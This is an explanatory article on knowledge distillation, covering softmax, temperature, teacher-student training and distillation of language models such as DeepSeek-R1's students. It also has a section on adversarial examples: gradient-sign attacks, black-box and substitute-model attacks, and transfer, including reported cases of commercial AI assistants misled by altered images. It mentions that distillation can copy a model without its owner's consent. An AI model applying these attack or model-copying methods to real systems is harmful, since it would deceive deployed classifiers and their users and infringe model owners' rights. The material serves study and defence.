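# Knowledge distillation: from compressing large networks to defending them

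## Classifiers, their outputs and adversarial examples

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another network or group of networks, the teacher. Engineers use it mostly to get a small model that does a large model's work with less computation. Security researchers have also tried it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Both uses depend on the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer.

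### From pixels to a predicted class

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. The input to an image classifier is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The resulting list goes to the next layer. Just before its final output, the network has one raw score for each class. These scores are called logits and can be any size, positive or negative.

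Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through a case small enough to check by hand: an image of four pixels and three classes, cat, chicken and dog. Suppose the logits come out as 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Chicken leads, but the scores are not yet probabilities. The softmax function makes them so. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

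$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class *i* and $p_i$ is its probability. The three exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to about 13.1, so the probabilities are 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is always the one with the highest logit.

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 100 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged. Chicken's logit is 1.2 higher than cat's, which makes chicken $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, times as probable. Doubling the logits to 2.0, 4.4 and 0.6 doubles the differences, which raises chicken's probability to 0.90 without changing the predicted class. Distillation scales the differences using temperature (T), a number that divides the logits before the softmax. The formula above is the ordinary case, T =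 1.

### Labels, loss and training

A network starts with arbitrary weights, and training adjusts them against examples whose answers people already know. The usual answer is a hard label, which names the correct class and nothing else. Written as numbers, a hard label has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other, so chicken is (0, 1, 0). Training then needs a loss, a single number for how far the prediction lies from the label. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy:

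$$L = -\sum_i y_i \log p_i$$

where $y_i$ is the target for class *i*. With a hard label every term but one drops out, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. If the four-pixel image does show a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −log 0.10, about 2.30. Confident mistakes cost most: the loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero.

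To reduce the loss, training needs the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each number in the model rises. For softmax combined with cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is the prediction minus the target. For the chicken image that gives (0.21, −0.31, 0.10), so the loss falls if the chicken logit goes up and the other two go down. Gradient descent takes a step against the gradient, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If a step could subtract the whole gradient from the logits directly, they would become 0.79, 2.51 and 0.20, chicken's probability would rise to 0.78 and the loss would drop to about 0.25. In practice the network computes the logits from its weights, so an algorithm called backpropagation carries the gradient backwards through the layers, and training adjusts the weights slightly, over many images and many rounds.

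Training can keep lowering the loss on an example after the model classifies it correctly. For a correctly classified chicken, the loss keeps falling as the probability of "chicken" rises from 0.69 towards 1. Dive into Deep Learning points out that a one-layer model that already classifies every training example correctly can lower its loss further just by scaling up its weights, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing its decisions.

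The loss formula also allows targets between 0 and 1. If a blurry photograph is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt, the expected loss is lowest when the model outputs exactly those probabilities. Distillation replaces the hard label with a teacher's probabilities.

### Small changes that alter the answer

A classifier can do well on images it has never seen and still fail on images that look identical to them. Researchers had earlier found similar failures in simpler systems. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early attacks of this kind to work from 1988 and to 2004 papers on spam filters. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was the starting point for deep image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial examples". Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar gradient-based method in the same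 year.

Szegedy and colleagues posed the search for adversarial examples as an optimisation problem. Given an image *x* and a wrong class *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that makes the classifier put *x* + *r* in class *l*, with every pixel still in the permitted range. In this strict sense, an adversarial example is the closest image to *x* that the classifier places in *l*. An attack that fixes the wrong class beforehand is called targeted, whereas an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. The exact problem is hard to solve for a neural network, so they instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for class *l*, and searched for a weighting that gave a small successful change.

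It worked on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although the alterations were hard to see even side by side with the originals. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changes of typically about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still got the right label, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size.

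### Measuring the change

"Smallest" means little without a measure of size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, however much each has changed.
- $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance: square the change to each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels have changed.

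The measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. The following figures are for an MNIST image, which has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels.

| Change to the image | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel by 0.01 | 784 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Turn one pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A limit of ten altered pixels allows large changes to a few pixels but forbids small changes to many, while a limit of 0.05 on each pixel's change does the opposite. Szegedy and colleagues used Euclidean distance, and later groups preferred either the number of pixels changed or the largest change to any pixel. A claim that a classifier resists attacks under one of these measures therefore doesn't establish that it resists them under the other two. Carlini and Wagner add that none of the three matches human perception perfectly.

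Some papers report the average distance an attack needs to succeed. Others set a maximum distance, usually written ε, and report the share of images that an attack can push into the wrong class within that limit.

### The input gradient

During training, the image stays fixed and the gradient measures how the loss changes with the weights. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and use the input gradient, which measures how the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter or darker. Backpropagation computes it efficiently, and it shows the attacker which way to change every pixel at once. Finding these directions by blind trial and error would be very slow in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

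Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the simplest attack on this idea, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

$J$ is the loss on the correct class, $\nabla_x J$ is its input gradient, and the sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss.

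Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small steps suffice by starting with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If there are *n* pixels and the weights have an average size of *m*, moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε × *m* × *n*. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and a change of 0.05 per pixel, the score moves by about 3.9, more than enough to overturn a lead of 1.2 like the chicken's. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.14. This gap widens as the number of pixels grows. They argued that modern networks, though not linear as a whole, behave almost linearly over short distances because designers choose components that are easy to train.

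The measurements fitted this explanation. A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of them wrong after a single step with ε = 0.25. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits in the ten-class task, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes to the digits were visible, but a step of 0.007 was enough to make GoogLeNet, a large classifier of colour photographs, mistake a panda for a gibbon in the paper's best-known picture. This step corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store.

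It is less certain that near-linearity is the root cause. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might lie in small, very improbable pockets scattered among ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence against this by showing that the wrong answer persists over a long stretch in the gradient's direction. More than a decade later, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) still finds no widely accepted explanation. It proposes that networks store more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap and an attacker can disturb one through the others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues more modestly that such overlap is sufficient for the weakness but not necessary.

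The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient to change an image in one step. Carlini and Wagner note that it was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest change. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Where the gradient is close to zero, both kinds of attack have no useful direction to follow, even if a misclassified image is nearby.

### Attacks from outside, and transfer

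Computing an input gradient exactly requires the model's weights. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows the whole system, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Intermediate cases are grey-box. White-box attacks are the right test for a defence that has to hold in the worst case.

Black-box attackers cannot see a model's weights, but they can still find adversarial examples in several ways. If the system returns probabilities or logits, they can alter an input slightly and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only the predicted class, they can start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move along the boundary between classes towards the original image. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

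Attackers can also make adversarial examples using a different model, because the examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools another that played no part in making it. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training images into two disjoint halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half and a third network, with the same layout as the first, on the second half. Then they made adversarial examples for the first network and showed them to the others. Transfer was limited. The second network got 26.2% wrong and the third 5.9%, against roughly 2.5% for random noise of about the same size. When the team pushed each change further in the same direction, from about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the larger size still caused errors on under 3% of images. An example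 is far more likely to fool other models if it goes well past the first model's decision boundary than if it only just crosses it.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer because networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a change to the input that fools one tends to fool the others. They tested whether a simple linear classifier made the same mistakes as a deep network on images altered to fool the deep network. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a much less linear network, the agreement with the deep network in such cases was only 54.3%. The researchers took this as evidence that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of transfer, though not all of it.

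Because adversarial examples transfer between models, an attacker does not need the target's weights. The attacker can train a substitute, compute gradients on it, and send the resulting images to the target. One way to train the substitute is on the target's outputs, which makes the substitute a student and the target its teacher. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced defensive distillation, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) cited the possibility of such substitutes to justify assuming that the attacker has access to the model.

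Adversarial examples can also fool current commercial systems. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribing altered images submitted through their ordinary browser interfaces. In one case, the models described a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed.

How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the model used to create it. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 image models and found that attacks transferred better when they came from networks trained on adversarial examples as a defense than when they came from ordinary networks. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 240,000 altered images and found that using examples from only one source model can substantially understate how vulnerable the target is.

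## The original purpose: a small model that does a large model's work

Training a model and running it make very different demands. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes an image classifier that Google trained for about six months on a large number of processor cores. Training can take that long because nobody is waiting for an answer, but a voice search has to return results almost at once. A model that runs on a phone also has to fit in the phone's memory and use little battery. A developer pays for training once, but pays for running the model with every query. The most accurate model a developer can train is therefore often too slow, too large or too expensive to use.

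An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models. The average is usually more accurate than any single model's prediction, because the models make different mistakes. But an ensemble of ten models of the same size needs ten times the memory and computation of one model for every prediction. Distillation began as a way to avoid this.

### From ensembles to single networks

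Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil set out the method in *Model Compression* (2006). They trained one neural network, the student, to imitate a large ensemble of many kinds of model, the teacher. They collected or created a large number of unlabelled inputs, ran them through the ensemble and trained the network on the ensemble's predictions as if these were the correct answers. With so much training data, the network was very unlikely to overfit, that is, to memorise its examples instead of learning the pattern behind them. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) reports the same advantage in its experiments.

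The difficulty was getting inputs that resemble the ones the student will receive in use, since it would learn little about real data from the ensemble's outputs on random numbers. The 2006 team wrote a procedure called MUNGE, which makes new examples by combining and perturbing existing ones.

On eight two-class problems, the student performed about as well as the ensemble and clearly beat the best single model in it. The student was also "1000 times smaller and 1000 times faster" than the ensemble, a figure quoted in *Model Compression for Dynamic Forecast Combination* (Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues, 2021). The difference was probably this large partly because the ensemble was bigger than it needed to be.

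In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), Ba and Caruana used the method to test whether shallow networks did worse than deep ones because they could not represent what deep networks learn or because ordinary training failed to find it. They trained networks with a single hidden layer to reproduce a deep teacher's logits, minimising the squared difference between the two sets of scores. On a standard speech task, the shallow students came close to the deep models' accuracy, in some cases with a similar number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights). The shallow networks therefore had the capacity to reach this accuracy, but training on the original labels was not enough to achieve it.

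That result has limits. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) repeated the image-recognition part of the work with convolutional networks as stronger teachers. These networks apply the same small filters across the whole image. The students had about as many parameters as their teachers but fell well short unless they also had several convolutional layers.

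### Knowledge as a mapping

Hinton and colleagues gave distillation its name and its usual justification. They argued that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how that knowledge could be transferred to a network of a different shape. They proposed a more abstract view, that the knowledge is the learned mapping from inputs to outputs. On this view, two networks with entirely different weights have the same knowledge if they give the same outputs, and a student network can acquire that knowledge by training on those outputs.

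The student does not have to be a neural network. On 90 data sets, Cerqueira and colleagues combined 30 forecasting models into ensembles and distilled the ensembles into single models. The best student was a rule-based model, which people can read more easily than a network. It performed about as well as the ensembles with a fraction of the computation.

The mapping view also explains why a student might do better learning from a teacher than from the original labels. Developers want a model that does well on new data, but ordinary training can only reward it for fitting the training examples. Hinton and colleagues reasoned that if a teacher already handles new data well, the student can learn to generalise in the same way. Part of the information about how the teacher generalises is in its probabilities for the wrong classes, which the labels don't include.

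Pruning and quantisation also reduce the computing resources a model needs, but both modify the large model's existing weights. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero so that the computer can skip them. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. A distilled student has its own weights and can have a different number of layers or a different design. Engineers often combine the methods. For example, Nvidia made its Minitron language models by pruning a large model and then distilling the original into the pruned model.

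Because distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, it can also serve to copy a model without its owner's consent.

### Digits and speech

The 2015 paper's first experiment used the MNIST digits. Hinton and colleagues trained a teacher with two hidden layers of 1,200 units each on all 60,000 training images, shifting each image by up to two pixels in any direction and applying strong regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting). The teacher made 67 errors on the test set, while a smaller network with two hidden layers of 800 units each and no regularisation made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the teacher's soft targets at T = 20, it made 74 errors.

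Distillation thus eliminated 72 of the 79 extra errors that the small network made compared with the large one. The student never saw shifted digits, but it benefited from what the teacher had learned from them. The experiment is weaker evidence for compression than it appears, though, because the student was still about half the teacher's size (about 1.3 million weights against 2.4 million, counting the connections). The network with 146 errors was also trained without regularisation or shifted images, so some of its extra errors may have come from its training rather than its size.

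The speech experiment used a slightly outdated version of the model behind Android voice search, with eight hidden layers and about 85 million parameters. For each short slice of sound, called a frame, the model chose among 14,000 classes of speech sound. After training on about 2,000 hours of spoken English, it classified 58.9% of frames correctly. The team then trained ten models of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights. Averaging their predictions raised accuracy to 61.1%, and a single model distilled from the ten reached 60.8%.

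The student kept more than 80% of the ensemble's gain and took a tenth of the computation to run. It was the same size as the single model it beat, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training targets better than the MNIST one does. The benefit to users was smaller, as the word error rate, the usual measure of how many words a recogniser gets wrong, fell from 10.9% to 10.7% for both the ensemble and the student.

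### Teachers that are too strong

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found that a better teacher often doesn't help the student more. They kept the student fixed and varied the teacher. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the student was ResNet18, an 18-layer network, and the teachers had 18, 34 or 50 layers.

| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's error when distillation stops early |
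|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.24% | – |
| ResNet18 | 30.24% | 30.57% | 29.01% |
| ResNet34 | 26.70% | 30.79% | 29.16% |
| ResNet50 | 23.85% | 30.95% | 29.35% |

The teachers improved from row to row while the students got slightly worse. With distillation used throughout training, every student did worse than the same network trained without a teacher.

Cho and Hariharan considered several explanations. A very accurate teacher is also very confident, so its probabilities might be too close to hard labels to teach anything extra. Raising the temperature, which spreads the probabilities out, did not remove the effect. The student might also have copied the large teacher successfully but gained nothing by it. To test this, they counted how often student and teacher disagreed on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One narrow student disagreed with a teacher three times as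 wide on 4.05% of test images, and with a teacher eight times as wide on 4.81%. They concluded that the student lacked the capacity to imitate the larger teacher. The ImageNet measurements fit this conclusion less well, because when distillation ran throughout training, the student's imitation loss was highest with the smallest teacher.

Inserting a medium-sized network between the large teacher and the small student did not help. Students improved when the imitation part of the loss was switched off before the end of training, leaving only the hard labels. As the last column of the table shows, they then did better than students trained the ordinary way, but the larger teachers still produced the worse students. Cho and Hariharan also got better students by stopping the teacher's own training early, so that the student could still imitate its solution.

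### How closely students match their teachers

A student can match its teacher's accuracy while making different mistakes. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates generalisation, the student's accuracy on new data, from fidelity, how well the student reproduces the teacher's predictions. The paper's simplest measure of fidelity is the share of test images on which the student and teacher choose the same class.

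Fidelity was nearly perfect in an easy case. When a small digit classifier trained on only 200 images was distilled into a network with the same architecture, using a much larger set of images, the two agreed on over 99% of the test set. Agreement was lower on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. A 56-layer network and a student with the same architecture agreed on less than 80% of test images, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the training data. Distilling five such networks into one gave at most 86% agreement. Students of an entirely different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well, so a good part of the agreement comes from both networks being right.

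When student and teacher have the same architecture, lack of capacity cannot explain why they disagree, because the student could in principle have ended up with the teacher's weights. Stanton and colleagues traced much of the problem to optimisation, since gradient descent from an ordinary starting point did not find weights that matched the teacher. In a simplified experiment with a 20-layer network, student and teacher agreed on 79% of the training data after 300 passes through it and on 83% after 5,000. The team then started the student at a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mixture, the student still matched the teacher poorly after training. At three eighths, agreement jumped to nearly 100%.

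A student sometimes benefits from imitating its teacher imperfectly. On CIFAR-100, some students outperformed teachers with the same architecture, which they could not have done by copying them exactly. When the teacher is a much better ensemble, closer imitation generally improves the student, although the most faithful student is not always the most accurate. Later findings are mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) distilled networks into students with the same architecture on reduced data sets and found that students that matched their teachers more closely gained more, though none matched them completely. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between agreement with the teacher and performance.

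Fidelity is secondary if the goal is only an accurate small model. Stanton and colleagues note that it becomes crucial when the student is meant to acquire other properties of the teacher, such as its robustness.

### Distilling language models

A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in a fixed vocabulary, and it predicts the next token from the text so far. In ordinary pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the target is a hard label, the token that comes next in the text. A developer can replace this label with a teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

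The commercial motive is the same as in 2006 but on a larger scale, since a popular language model typically costs far more to run over its lifetime than to train. Developers can also get a capable small model without distillation, by training it on much more text than its size would normally justify. Reports have conflicted on which method works better. Distillation improved the Gemma, Minitron and AFM model families, but another team found that it produced worse models than ordinary pretraining.

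Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, compared the two at equal cost. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and measured each model's cross-entropy on text it had not seen. Their estimate of the total computation is roughly

$$C \approx 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)D_S + 3F(N_T)D_T$$

$F(N)$ is the computation a model with $N$ parameters needs to process one token. The first term is the computation for training the student on $D_S$ tokens, and the factor of 3 covers both prediction and backpropagation. The second is for running the teacher over the same tokens to get its probabilities. The third is for training the teacher on $D_T$ tokens, and it can be left out if the teacher already exists.

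If a student has 1 billion parameters, an existing teacher has 7 billion, and computation grows in proportion to size, then each token takes 3 units of computation to train the student and 7 to run the teacher. Distillation therefore takes 10 units per token and ordinary training takes 3, so ordinary training could process 3.3 times as many tokens with the same computation. Distillation is worthwhile only if the teacher's probabilities improve the student more than that extra text would.

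Whether distillation gives a better small model than ordinary training depends on the amount of computation available. When a teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation gives better results up to a certain amount of computation, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that point ordinary training catches up, because a student trained on enough data is limited only by its own size, while a distilled student is also limited by its teacher. If a developer needs just one student and would have to train the teacher first, ordinary training gives the better model at every compute budget in the study. These results are for prediction loss on English web text, and could differ for a developer who cares about particular skills.

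Busbridge and colleagues also found that a teacher can be too strong. As the teacher's loss fell, the student's loss fell at first and then rose. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for longer could do as well as a large one. The researchers concluded that the gap between teacher and student is one of learning capacity, meaning both what a network can represent and how well training can optimise it. The difference in size that Cho and Hariharan described is then a special case of this gap.

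DeepSeek's R1 models are a well-documented example of distillation after pretraining. In January 2025 the Chinese company released R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, and six students built on existing Qwen and Llama models. It trained the students on about 800,000 examples compiled using R1. The table shows some of the results from the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), as the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

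| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning, no teacher | 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 |

The last row is a control. DeepSeek took a Qwen model the same size as its best Qwen student and trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers that the model generates itself. That model scored 25.6 points lower on the competition problems than the student trained on R1's solutions. This doesn't show that distillation is cheaper overall, because training R1 also cost money.

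R1's students learned from text that R1 had written, without access to its probabilities, as many distilled language models now do. At each position, the target is the one token that the teacher produced, which is again a hard label, but one generated by a model. If the teacher gave one word a probability of 60% and another 40%, the text contains only the word that was picked. The student can learn the proportions from many similar passages, but a long passage rarely occurs twice. The method is much simpler, though, because the student can use a different vocabulary from the teacher's and the developer needs only the teacher's answers.

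## Soft targets and temperature

A soft target is a training target that gives the teacher's probability for every class, including the classes the teacher did not pick. The text that R1's students learned from did not include these probabilities.

Hinton and colleagues used the example of a BMW photograph to illustrate what these extra numbers add. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" only a tiny probability, but one still many times higher than the probability it gives "carrot". With the hard label "BMW", both probabilities are zero.

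These probabilities also vary between images of the same class. One handwritten 2 might have a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another might have the reverse. The first looks a little like a 3 and the second a little like a 7. Both have the same hard label, so a student trained on hard labels gets no direct information about the difference.

### Making small probabilities count

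At T = 1 these differences barely affect the loss. Suppose a student reverses the two small probabilities for the first example of a 2, giving one in a billion to 3 and one in a million to 7. Its cross-entropy is only about 0.000007 higher than if it had matched the teacher exactly. Giving the correct digit 99% instead of almost 100% raises the cross-entropy by about 0.01, more than a thousand times as much. Training therefore does very little to correct the reversed probabilities.

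Raising the temperature gives such mistakes more weight. Dividing the logits by a larger T brings them closer together, so the softmax moves probability from the top class to the others. The table shows this for a teacher with three classes and logits of 10, 6 and 0.

| Temperature | BMW (logit 10) | Garbage truck (logit 6) | Carrot (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.00004 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.006 |
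| 5 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The classes rank in the same order of probability at every temperature. The garbage truck is about 400 times as probable as the carrot at T = 1 and only 3.3 times as probable at T = 5, but at T = 5 both probabilities are large enough to matter to the loss. Similarly, for the handwritten 2, counting only the classes 2, 3 and 7, swapping the probabilities of 3 and 7 raises the loss by about 0.027 at T = 20, about 4,000 times as much as at T = 1.

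*The Distributional View of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes temperature as a position on a smooth curve between two extremes. As T approaches zero, the top class's probability approaches one and the soft target becomes a hard label chosen by the teacher. As T grows without limit, the probabilities of all classes become equal.

### The training procedure

Distillation with soft targets and hard labels works as follows:

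1. Train the teacher in the ordinary way.
2. Choose the inputs for training the student, known as the transfer set. These can be the teacher's own training examples or unlabelled data.
3. Run each input through the teacher, divide its logits by T and apply the softmax. If the teacher is an ensemble, average its members' probabilities. The result is the soft target.
4. Run the same input through the student, divide its logits by the same T and compute the cross-entropy with the soft target.
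5. If the correct label is known, also compute the student's ordinary cross-entropy with the hard label, using the same student logits at T = 1.
6. Add the two losses, usually with a smaller weight on the hard label, and adjust the student's weights to reduce the total.
7. After training, use the student at T = 1.

The combined loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H(y, q^{(1)}) + \alpha\,T^2\,H(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)})$$

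$H$ is cross-entropy with the target written first, $y$ is the hard label, $p$ is the teacher's probabilities and $q$ is the student's. The numbers in brackets are the temperatures, and α sets the weight of the soft targets. The factor T² keeps the two terms in balance when T changes. Many papers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of cross-entropy for the second term, which gives the same gradient because the two differ only by an amount that does not depend on the student.

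This loss is still in use. *TinyCNN* (2026) uses it, including the T² factor, to train a 193,000-parameter network that recognises plant diseases on a device. *The Distributional View of Knowledge Distillation* applies the same weighted sum to language models, giving equal weight to the correct next token and the match with the teacher.

The hard labels help because a small student usually cannot match the soft targets exactly, and Hinton and colleagues found that it was better for the student to err towards the correct answer. They generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the hard labels, though they used a relative weight of 0.5 in their speech experiment. In later work, according to the formulas in Cho and Hariharan's paper, the popular setting is a weight of 0.9 on the hard labels and a T of 3 to 5. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error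 Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2021) gives the same standard values, but its students on CIFAR-100 did better as the weight on the soft targets rose.

If teacher and student both use T = 5 in training, a student that matches the teacher's targets perfectly also gives the teacher's probabilities at T = 1. If the student instead matched the T = 5 targets in the table with its own softmax at T = 1, its logits would be only a fifth as far apart as the teacher's, and in use it would give the BMW a probability of 0.63, where the teacher gives 0.98. Defensive distillation also switches from a high temperature in training to T = 1 in use, but does so to hinder attackers.

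*Logit Standardization in Knowledge Distillation* (2024) questions whether the teacher and student need to share a temperature. It argues that the student only has to preserve the relations between the teacher's logits, and sets the temperature based on the spread of the logits.

### The gradient and the factor T²

Let $v_i$ be the teacher's logits and $z_i$ the student's, with $p_i$ and $q_i$ the matching probabilities at temperature T. The soft-target loss is $C = -\sum_j p_j \log q_j$, and the softmax gives

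$$\log q_j = \frac{z_j}{T} - \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

If $z_i$ rises slightly, the first term rises at a rate of 1/T, but only for class *i*. The second term, the logarithm of the sum, rises at a rate of $q_i/T$ for every class. Weighting these changes by the teacher's probabilities, which add up to one, gives

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i)$$

At T = 1 this gradient is the prediction minus the target. At higher temperatures it shrinks, partly because of the factor 1/T in front. The two networks' probabilities also move closer together, which makes $q_i - p_i$ smaller, roughly in proportion to 1/T once T is large. The gradient of the soft-target loss therefore falls roughly as 1/T², while the gradient of the hard-label loss, always computed at T = 1, stays the same. Without a correction, raising T would also reduce the teacher's influence. Multiplying the soft-target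 loss by T² prevents this.

The student in this example has swapped the teacher's logits for the garbage truck and the carrot, so its logits are 10, 0 and 6 instead of 10, 6 and 0. Training should raise the student's logit for the garbage truck, and the table gives the size of the gradient on that logit.

| Temperature | Difference in probability | Gradient | Gradient × T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
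| 5 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.087 | 0.0044 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 1.95 |

Between T = 5 and T = 100, the plain gradient falls to about 1/200 of its size, while the corrected gradient only doubles. The balance is much less stable between T = 1 and T = 5, where the corrected gradient grows 55-fold, because the mistake barely shows in the softmax output at T = 1.

### When distillation becomes logit matching

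The student's logit for the garbage truck is 6 too low, and the last column of the table approaches 2, which is 6 divided by the number of classes. At high temperatures, then, the gradient depends directly on the difference between the student's and teacher's logits.

To see why, note that $e^x$ is close to 1 + *x* when *x* is small. If T is large compared with the logits, and there are *N* classes,

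$$q_i \approx \frac{1 + z_i/T}{N + \sum_j z_j/T}$$

and the same holds for the teacher with $v$ in place of $z$. Hinton and colleagues then assumed that the logits have a mean of zero for each input, separately for teacher and student. The sums in the denominators disappear, leaving

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{NT^2}(z_i - v_i)$$

Apart from the constant in front, this is the gradient of $\frac{1}{2}(z_i - v_i)^2$, half the squared difference between the two logits. In this limit, distillation is equivalent to the earlier method of training the student directly on the teacher's logits. *A Note on Knowledge Distillation Loss Function for Object Classification* (2021) derives this equivalence by assuming infinite temperature and zero-mean logits.

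The zero-mean assumption matters because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A student with logits of 110, 106 and 100 therefore has the lowest possible distillation loss, although its squared error on the logits is 30,000. This makes direct logit matching stricter than distillation at any temperature. Kim and colleagues derived the high-temperature limit without the assumption and found that distillation matches the differences between logits but leaves their average free. In their experiments, the teacher's logits summed to nearly zero, but the student's sum moved further from zero as the temperature rose.

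### Very negative logits

Temperature also determines how strongly training pushes the student to match the teacher's logits for very unlikely classes. At low temperatures these classes have almost no probability, so their logits hardly affect the loss. Direct logit matching weights all logits equally, so an error of 5 on the carrot's logit adds as much to the loss as an error of 5 on the BMW's.

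One reason to ignore these logits is that the teacher's training left them nearly unconstrained. With a hard label, the gradient on a wrong class's logit equals that class's probability. Once the carrot's probability is down to 0.00004, training hardly changes its logit, and the loss would be almost the same if that logit were −5 instead of 0. The exact value may be mostly noise, and a small student would waste capacity copying it.

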